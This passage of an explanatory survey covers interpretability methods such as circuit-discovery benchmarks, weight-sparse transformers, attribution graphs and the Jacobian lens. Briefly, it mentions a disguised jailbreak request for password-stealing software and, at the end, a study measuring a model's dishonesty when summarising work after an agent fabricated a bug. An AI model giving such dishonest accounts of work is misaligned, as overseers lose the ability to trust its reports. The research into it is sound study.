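Mask learning minimises the gap between the outputs of the full model and the masked one, plus a penalty for large circuits. Afterwards the program rounds each mask value to 0 or 1. Unlike methods that score edges one at a time, mask learning can account for interactions between edges. But if either of two edges would be enough, the size penalty favours dropping one, and the choice may be arbitrary.

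Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared these methods on four tasks and four open-weight models. For a circuit $C$ they define faithfulness as

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. Since a single circuit's score depends on its size, they measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, and combine the results in two ways:

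$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $k$ is the share of edges in the circuit. If a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 over half the range of $k$ and 1.5 over the other half, its CPR is 1 and its CMD is 0.5. CPR is higher when the circuits do the task better, even if they outperform the full model, so leaving out the negative name movers can raise it. A lower CMD is better because it means the circuits behave more like the full model.

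The table gives CMD for the indirect-object task in two models and for difficult school science questions in Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows how well each method ranks the true edges above the others in a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Method | GPT-2 Small, names | Qwen2.5 0.5B, names | Llama 3.1 8B, science | Known circuit |
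|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| The same, with gradients averaged along the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching, whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.74 |

Averaging gradients along the inputs gave the best results overall. Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 Small. It is so slow that Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it, and it tests each edge separately, so it can miss combined effects. The rankings call for some caution, because the method with the best overall scores did slightly worse than ordinary attribution patching in the last column. A circuit can evidently reproduce a model's behaviour well without containing the right edges.

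Three teams entered eight methods in a competition on the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging the scores from four methods raised CPR on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small from 1.85 to 2.43. Another team discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data. This matched or slightly beat the best earlier CMD on several tasks, but did worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, where its CMD was 0.45, against 0.14 for averaged gradients. The best methods already have a CMD of 0.03 or below on the indirect-object task, so it can no longer be used to tell them apart.

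### Different circuits for the same behaviour

These comparisons depend on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate nodes or edges. No two of the earlier studies it compares made the same six choices. In the MIB tests on GPT-2 Small, the circuits found by attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when the method used activations from a second prompt and 0.29 when it used average activations. The final test also used activations from a second prompt, which favoured the circuits found that way.

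Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran ACDC on the indirect-object task with two kinds of ablation and the same threshold. The circuits averaged 353 edges when ACDC replaced activations with those from another prompt and 2,195 when it set them to zero. Even with the first kind of ablation, the result depended on the arbitrary order in which ACDC went through the heads within each layer. Across the runs, 608 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 174 appeared in all of them.

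Chen and colleagues then searched deliberately for different circuits. They learned a mask that selected edges able to perform the task with all other edges set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges. The two resulting circuits, which they call sheaves because they work in isolation, had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both produced the right name every time but shared only 96 edges, about twice the 46 expected from two random sets of those sizes. After 20 searches, only 11 edges were common to every sheaf.

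They explain this with a combinatorial argument. If many edges each make a small contribution to the logit difference, many subsets can have nearly the same total. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 edges out of 40, and a subset can rank "Mary" above "John" without matching the total exactly.

Some of the variety among circuits comes from requiring them only to choose between two names, and a stricter target makes them more alike. Chen and colleagues ran another mask-learning method, Edge Pruning, several times from different random starting points. When the circuits only had to get the task right, the least similar pair shared 6 per cent of their combined edges. This rose to 34 per cent when the circuits had to match the full model's probabilities for every token.

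A sheaf with three edges shows how misleading that can be. Its edges run from the embeddings to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. This sheaf produced the right name 86.7 per cent of the time, although Wang and colleagues had found that head 10.7 works against the right answer. A plausible explanation is that, without any input to its queries and keys, the head spreads its attention evenly over the text and so lowers the logit of "John" twice, once for each mention, and that of "Mary" only once. If so, the sheaf gets the right name by a different mechanism from the full model's.

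Finding several circuits for one task may also reflect real redundancy. In Wang and colleagues' example of two circuits that each suffice, finding both is correct, and GPT-2 Small does contain backup heads. Chen and colleagues argue that their sheaves differ from backup heads because they are active during normal operation, not only after damage. But if the second sheaf were an independent spare, the model should still work without the first. Removing the first sheaf reduces accuracy to 46 per cent, about the level of guessing, even though 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges remain. The 96 shared edges may be essential, or the remaining edges may interfere with the second sheaf. The search also rewarded sheaves whose removal broke the model, which biased it against finding simple spares.

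Chen and colleagues conclude that circuits are meaningful and causally relevant, but that each is only one of many that could explain the behaviour. This is a bigger problem for circuits whose only evidence is a faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues also tested what individual heads attend to and write while the rest of the model was running, and those results would hold even if a different set of edges passed the same faithfulness test.

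### Models trained with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train models whose circuits are easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Neurons in such a model have few connections, so training is less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

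They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they learned a mask to find the smallest circuit that reached a set level of accuracy with everything else fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the full model severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

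One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has nine connections. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to either kind of opening quote, while another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening quote and copies the value, whose sign determines the closing quote.

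Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head responds if the average is above a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so only the nested list passes the threshold. But after 40 tokens, two brackets give only 0.05, so the model should treat a nested list as a flat one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model made this error on long lists, and that dense models of similar ability did too.

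These are favourable cases. Gao and colleagues hand-picked the three circuits because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections, so someone might have found it without knowing the task. Those of the bracket circuit have about 1,500, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without task-specific data. They also acknowledge that replacing activations with averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness, so a circuit's small size alone doesn't rule out other circuits.

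A circuit describes what a weight does on one task, but the weight may do something else on other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) therefore looks for explanations of single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained this way, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70M.

Gao and colleagues' sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use. At a fixed size, setting more parameters to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Adding parameters while keeping the number of nonzero ones constant improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They don't expect sparse models to ever be as efficient as dense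 ones.

Gao and colleagues have also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a sparse model alongside small networks, called bridges, that translate activations between the two models at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change on a task about colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. Both tests used a four-layer dense model. For large models, they suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of behaviours, such as deception or refusals.

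## Attribution graphs in large models

The 26-head circuit for the indirect-object task covers one sentence pattern in a small model. Larger models have many more heads, and a single head is often the wrong unit to study. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite an attempt to interpret GPT-2's heads, which failed for more than 90 per cent of them. They suspect attention superposition, in which several heads share one job and each head contributes to several. Neurons are no easier to interpret, since a single neuron may respond to both academic citations and Korean text.

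Researchers at Anthropic therefore looked for smaller units. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the model's MLPs with a trained substitute made of features, then traces how these features affect one another on a single prompt. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

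### Replacing the MLPs

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation at one point in the model, but not how an MLP turned its input into its output. A transcoder learns that step. It reads the MLP's input and predicts its output using a few active features. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature strengths $z^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

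$$z^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\, z^{k}$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises both errors and active features.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. The largest for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token, and an error of about 11.5 per cent. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with a transcoder, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only half of the test prompts, partly because errors compound from layer to layer. The test was fairly hard, since it used only tokens the original model had predicted correctly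 with less than 80 per cent confidence.

Cross-layer features make graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in layer 1. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and this is missing from the shorter one. If the original model works that way, the shorter graph misrepresents its mechanism.

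To study one prompt, the researchers correct the substitute's errors by adding the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs at every layer and position. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values in the original run, as Golden did for his linear maps. This "local replacement model" gives exactly the same logits as the original on that prompt. Even a bad transcoder would match with large enough corrections, so the match isn't evidence that the transcoder is good.

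### Building the graph

The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error corrections and the most likely output tokens. An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = z_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} (d_s^{\ell})^\top J_{\ell}\; r_t$$

where $z_s$ is the source's strength, $d_s^\ell$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $r_t$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J_\ell$ covers every route between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. All of these routes are linear, so a target's input is the sum of its incoming edges.

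Suppose a "Texas" feature has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, which raises the logit of "Austin". "Texas" then contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 to the input of "say Austin". If a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.2 and an error node contributes −0.2, the total input is 3.0. This is above the feature's threshold of, say, 1.5, so "say Austin" is active at 3.0. Without "Texas", its input would be 1.0, which is below the threshold, so it would be inactive.

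Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node to add up to 1, which gives a matrix $N$. The influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is then

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I-N)^{-1} - I$$

because $N^2$ covers paths of two steps, $N^3$ paths of three, and so on. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then prune the edges in a similar way. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges, but that can still mean hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

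A person then labels the features and groups similar ones into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering algorithms, but none could produce all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another clustering method to reduce the manual work.

In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital". Both "Texas" and "say a capital" then feed into "say Austin". The graph also contains a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". Haiku therefore seems to compute the answer in two steps and to use a memorised shortcut at the same time.

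### Testing the graph in the original model

This describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the same features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it give answers that were not capitals. When the researchers suppressed "Texas" in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, although some needed a stronger intervention.

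Some of these results are less informative than they look. Lindsey and colleagues hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer, so an intervention has no indirect effects before that layer, and the direct effect of one feature on another must match the graph up to there. The method may therefore have partly guaranteed that "Texas" would weaken, but it did not guarantee that the answer would change to "Sacramento". The researchers also consider effects on the output their most important evidence, and they chose their labels and groups before seeing the intervention results.

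The researchers also had to use strong interventions. Setting a feature to zero often didn't change the answer, so they set it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that interventions capture only part of each mechanism, which would explain why zero often wasn't enough. Values this far from normal may activate pathways that the model doesn't ordinarily use, as in the patching experiments of Grant and colleagues.

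Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence that the graphs predicted. The average rank correlation was 0.72. In another test, they made the same changes to the 18-layer model and its local replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they differed more with each further layer, especially in size. Claims about a feature's effect one or two layers later are therefore safer than claims about long chains of effects.

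### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an analyst can't trace influence back beyond them. Ameisen and colleagues measure the problem with two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of starting at an error node. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, averaged over nodes and weighted by their importance.

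The two can differ considerably. Suppose "Austin" gets 80 per cent of its input from "say Austin", which gets 75 per cent of its own from "Texas", which in turn gets all of its input from the token "Dallas". Errors supply the rest. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. Weighting the three nodes by their influence on the output (1, 0.8 and 0.6) gives a completeness score of

$$\frac{1(0.8)+0.8(0.75)+0.6(1)}{1+0.8+0.6} \approx 0.83$$

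The 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". Its graph for this prompt had a replacement score of 0.61, meaning that 39 per cent of the influence on the answer started in error nodes. The completeness score was 0.80. With separate transcoders for each layer, the share from error nodes was 63 per cent, although the completeness score was almost the same at 0.78. These figures are for a single prompt.

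Errors can also hide the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, disguised with misspellings and random capital letters, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out why. The transcoder probably did badly because such text is unlike most of its training data. This seriously limits the use of attribution graphs to study attacks on models.

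Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when a prompt names a well-known person. An analyst needs to know that these are off to explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, but the graph doesn't include them. The researchers found the features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin".

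Lindsey and colleagues report that, by their own judgement, the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successful cases, and even there they believe they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Transcoders may not be necessary. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did substantially better than the 18-layer model's own neurons when weakly active neurons were set to zero. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that, with 10 to 100 active units, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest features did not. Using all the neurons would remove the reconstruction error but make the graph much larger.

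### Finding the heads behind an edge

Because the attention weights are frozen, attribution graphs also don't show why heads attend to particular tokens. An edge from the token "Dallas" to a feature at the last position shows only that information moved between them. Ameisen and colleagues say that this gap makes many graphs essentially useless, including Haiku's graph for the Aunt Sally prompt.

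QK attribution can explain a head's attention scores, but the analyst first has to know which heads carried the information. A transcoder edge may span many layers, and at each one the information can stay in the residual stream or pass through any head. With 12 heads per layer, there are $13^5 = 371{,}293$ possible routes across five layers, not counting the different positions each route could pass through.

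Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then has a part that passes through attention, a part that passes through the MLP and a part that stays in the stream. The attention part is a sum over heads, and the term for head $h$ is its head loading:

$$L_h = \alpha^{h}_{ts}\; z_s\, z_t\; \big(f_t^\top W_{OV}^{h} f_s\big)$$

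Here $\alpha^h_{ts}$ is the head's attention from the target's position to the source's, $z_s$ and $z_t$ are the strengths of the two features, and $f_s$ and $f_t$ are their directions. Suppose the strengths are 4 and 2. A head with an attention weight of 0.5 and a bracketed expression equal to 0.3 has a loading of 1.2. Another head with a weight of 0.9 and a bracketed expression equal to 0.01 has a loading of about 0.07, so it contributes much less to the edge even though it attends more strongly.

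In one example, Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku, in French, for the opposite of "petit" ("small"), and the model answered "grand" ("large"). The original graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features but did not explain the change in meaning. Head loadings showed that a limited set of heads carried these edges. QK attribution then showed that "opposite" features in the query and "adjective" features in the key raised the heads' scores. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features in the query, Haiku predicted synonyms of "petit", such as "faible".

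This method omits transcoders, so effects that pass through an MLP are no longer linear, and the edges for those effects may be hard to interpret or may apply only to the exact prompt. Kamath and colleagues also tried replacing or decomposing the attention outputs, which would have let them keep the transcoders. They rejected these options because errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

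Another approach is to simplify the model's attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrained GPT-2 to attend to fewer tokens. In one example, the number of heads behind an edge fell from more than 40 to five. Across ten graphs, the retrained model needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90 per cent of the attribution. Strictly speaking, these graphs explain the retrained model, not the original GPT-2.

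### Replacing attention as well

OpenMOSS, a research group at Fudan University in Shanghai, replaces the attention layers too. Its substitute, Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), has thousands of small heads per layer, each of which can write along only one direction. At position $t$, the strength of head $h$ is

$$z_t^h = \sum_{j\le t}\alpha_{tj}^h\,(w_v^h\cdot x_j)$$

where $w_v^h$ is the direction that the head reads at earlier positions. Only the heads with the highest strengths contribute to the output. For Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues replaced the 32 heads in each layer with about 32,000, of which 128 are active per token. Training minimises the squared difference from the real attention layer's output.

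About a quarter of the Lorsa heads that He and colleagues found were spread over several of the original heads, which supports the idea of attention superposition. In Pythia-160M, for example, a Lorsa head that predicts a repeated "you" corresponded almost equally to two ordinary induction heads. They also used a language model to rate how easy the Lorsa heads were to interpret, compared with features from sparse autoencoders. Lorsa did better in six of 24 comparisons, worse in three and about the same in 15.

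In February 2026, according to its software package *Llamascopium*, OpenMOSS introduced "complete replacement models", which combine Lorsa with transcoders. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that users of Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, could generate attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B using both methods. They demonstrated this with a new version of the Dallas graph that includes Lorsa heads as extra nodes. Selecting a head shows which query and key features, alone and in pairs, contributed most to its attention. They did not report a measure of how faithfully the graphs describe Qwen. Adding Lorsa's approximations to those of the transcoders could introduce the kind of accumulated error that Kamath and colleagues were trying to avoid.

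Researchers outside Anthropic can also make graphs without Lorsa. An open-source library called circuit-tracer implements the original method, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to a version of Gemma 3 that accepts images. Training the transcoders takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one Nvidia H100 chip would take about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with 2 million features, and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features. Gemma Scope 2 provides ready-made transcoders for Gemma 3. However, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* warns that tracing circuits in the larger models can still take a lot of compute, and suggests using narrower transcoders.

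### From one prompt to others

An attribution graph depends on the attention weights, active features and errors of one run. The Dallas graph is therefore evidence of two-step reasoning on that prompt, but Haiku could rely mainly on the shortcut for another city. The Oakland graph has the same structure, but the researchers chose that prompt to match the first. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs" and say they can't guarantee similar mechanisms elsewhere.

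Graphs are hard to compare because the same concept may appear as different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to have more specific features, which made the problem worse. Grouping features by hand can hide these differences, but the groups may contain different features on every prompt.

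The transcoder's weights offer a more general view, since they are the same for every prompt. The fixed connection $V_{st}$ between two features comes from what the source writes to the residual stream and what the target reads from it. But many large connections join features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. To reduce the importance of these connections, Ameisen and colleagues use

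$$V^{*}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_s z_t]}{\mathbb{E}[z_t]}\;V_{st}$$

where the averages are over a large body of text. If two features are never active together, the result is zero, however large $V_{st}$ is. Unfortunately, this also removes connections through which one feature always keeps another inactive. The formula ignores connections that pass through attention, too.

The approach worked best on two-digit addition, where the researchers could run all 10,000 problems and plot which ones activated each feature. Most connections between features then made sense. For example, a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 fed into features for sums that end in 5. Before they had those plots, they labelled features from ordinary text and made many mistakes, such as taking the "6 plus 9" feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5.

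## Concepts a model uses without saying them

To complete the Dallas prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the concept of Texas, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Finding this concept with an attribution graph took a transcoder with millions of features, which people then had to label. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens (J-lens) in July 2026. The J-lens needs only one matrix per layer, and its directions are already labelled with tokens from the model's vocabulary.

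### The Jacobian lens

The lens estimates how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects what the model writes, at that position or later. On a single prompt, the Jacobian gives the effect of the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ on the final stream at position $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 passages of text similar to a model's training data:

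$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the usual normalisation and unembedding:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a ranking of the words the activation tends to make the model output. The logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ leaves the activation unchanged. Unlike Golden's matrices, $J_\ell$ is the same for all text, but it is only approximate for any particular text.

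Averaging removes effects that depend on a particular context. Suppose one direction raises the logit of "spider" by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in three contexts, and another changes it by 3, −2 and −1. The averages are 0.5 and 0, so the lens links only the first direction to "spider", even though the second raises the logit by 3 in the first context.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, applies the J-lens to Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model with 34 layers. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens gives "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" is the top word from layers 22 to 24, before words for body parts such as "legs" and "claws" replace it.

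Each token has a J-lens vector, which is its row of $W_U J_\ell$. There are more tokens than dimensions, so J-lens vectors can usually add up to any activation, in many different ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that a few of these vectors can produce with no negative strengths:

$$h = \sum_{i\in S} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

$k$ is usually 25 or less. With $k = 1$ and three vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane, the J-space would be three rays from the origin. An activation between two rays would split into its J-space component, which is the nearest point on a ray, and a remainder.

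In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical position. Together they explain at most 10 per cent of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explain, so most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

### From spider to ant

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. To find out whether the model uses this concept, Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" with "ant". If $V$ contains the two J-lens vectors and $V^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse, which finds the strength of each, the swap is

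$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two strengths. If "spider" has a strength of 5 and "ant" a strength of 1, the swap subtracts four times the "spider" vector and adds four times the "ant" vector. Everything perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. After this change at every token position, the model answered "6".

A similar swap worked across languages. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered with the Chinese word for "big", and the lens also showed the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

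Arithmetic is a more demanding test, because the same number should have different effects at different steps. Sonnet 4.5 correctly answers 49 to "(4+17)*2+7=", and the lens shows the intermediate results 21 and 42. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 (63 + 7) much more likely, and replacing 21 with 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely. The later steps therefore use the swapped number instead of just passing it to the output. Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

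In a larger test, Gurnee and colleagues used 50 factual questions that each involve one unspoken intermediate concept, and swapped that concept for a random one of the same kind. The model's top answer changed to match the new concept in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit lens or tuned lens directions succeeded substantially less often.

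Swaps of the concept took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. If the "spider" vector worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

Another possibility is that directions outside the J-space would work just as well. To check, the researchers built a vector for each concept without using the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that imply the same concept in different ways, and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space component, typically 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and a remainder. On 90 questions, they swapped one part at a time:

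| What the researchers swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that even the remainder acts mainly through the J-space, because later layers use the remainder to write the new concept back into the J-space. This is probably right, but holding the coordinates fixed also keeps the original concept in the J-space, and the remainder may have some influence of its own that is too weak to override that concept.

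Makelov and colleagues warned about dormant directions, which are normally inactive but can change a model's output when someone intervenes on them. J-lens vectors are strong candidates for such directions because the method selects directions with downstream effects. However, "spider" already appears in the lens before any intervention, which suggests that its direction is not dormant.

### One concept for many questions

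If later computations share one representation of a country, swapping it for another country's should change the answers to several different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" inside Sonnet 4.5 changed the model's answer for the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the currency changed to the yuan. Anthropic argues that the swap would have changed at most one of these answers if the model kept separate copies of "France" for different questions.

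The full test was less successful. Gurnee and colleagues tested four kinds of concept (countries, months, animals and numbers), with four questions about each kind and 12 swaps per question. The matching answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number swaps did. *J-Space* reasonably takes the overall result as evidence that the model reuses concepts, but not that the swapped vector fully controls the answer.

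Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the vectors for single number tokens. The results can't distinguish between these explanations. They support sharing for countries, where the concept was strongly present, but not yet for every concept a model uses.

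The model's weights also give evidence of sharing. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but gives no such boost to the output directions of individual neurons. Some amplification is expected because Gurnee and colleagues derived the vectors from their effects on later layers.

Some attention heads copy J-lens vectors to other positions particularly strongly and accurately. Removing the top 1 per cent of these heads left only 67 per cent of the lens's 25 highest-ranked words in the top 25 at the worst-affected layers, compared with 86 per cent when random heads were removed. The model's next-token prediction changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent when random heads were removed.

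### What the model can do without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 Spanish passages that didn't name their language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model processed the question. When asked to name the language, the model output "French". When asked for a famous author in that language, it output Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence.

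"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so someone reading only the lens could not tell that the model needed this representation for some tasks but not others.

Other information enters the J-space only when the model needs it to answer a question. A model continuing a text with lines of a fixed width has to track how many characters it has written. In one such passage, no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the replacement changed the answer from F to S.

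They then suppressed the J-space more generally. At each position, they removed the ten most active J-lens directions across a band of layers, except those for the model's ten most likely next tokens. In the heaviest version, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to nearly zero, although most next-token predictions on ordinary text stayed the same. The suppression hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification or finding answers in a passage. Performance on summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on maths problems fell less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

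Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a division between automatic and flexible processing, but they can't predict which tasks need the J-space. The results also fit a different division. In most of the unaffected tasks, the model chooses an option or copies words from a passage, while in most of the others it has to produce new words. Removing word directions could especially hurt tasks that require new words, even when the most likely next words are exempt. The Spanish experiment is better evidence for the researchers' explanation, because continuing a passage also requires new words.

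If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then training it to say different things should change its behaviour even when it doesn't say them. To test this, the researchers took about 10,000 unfinished task transcripts, added a request to reflect, and trained Haiku 4.5 only on written reflections about principles such as honesty. They then tested the model, without asking it to reflect, on summarising its work after an agent had fabricated a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

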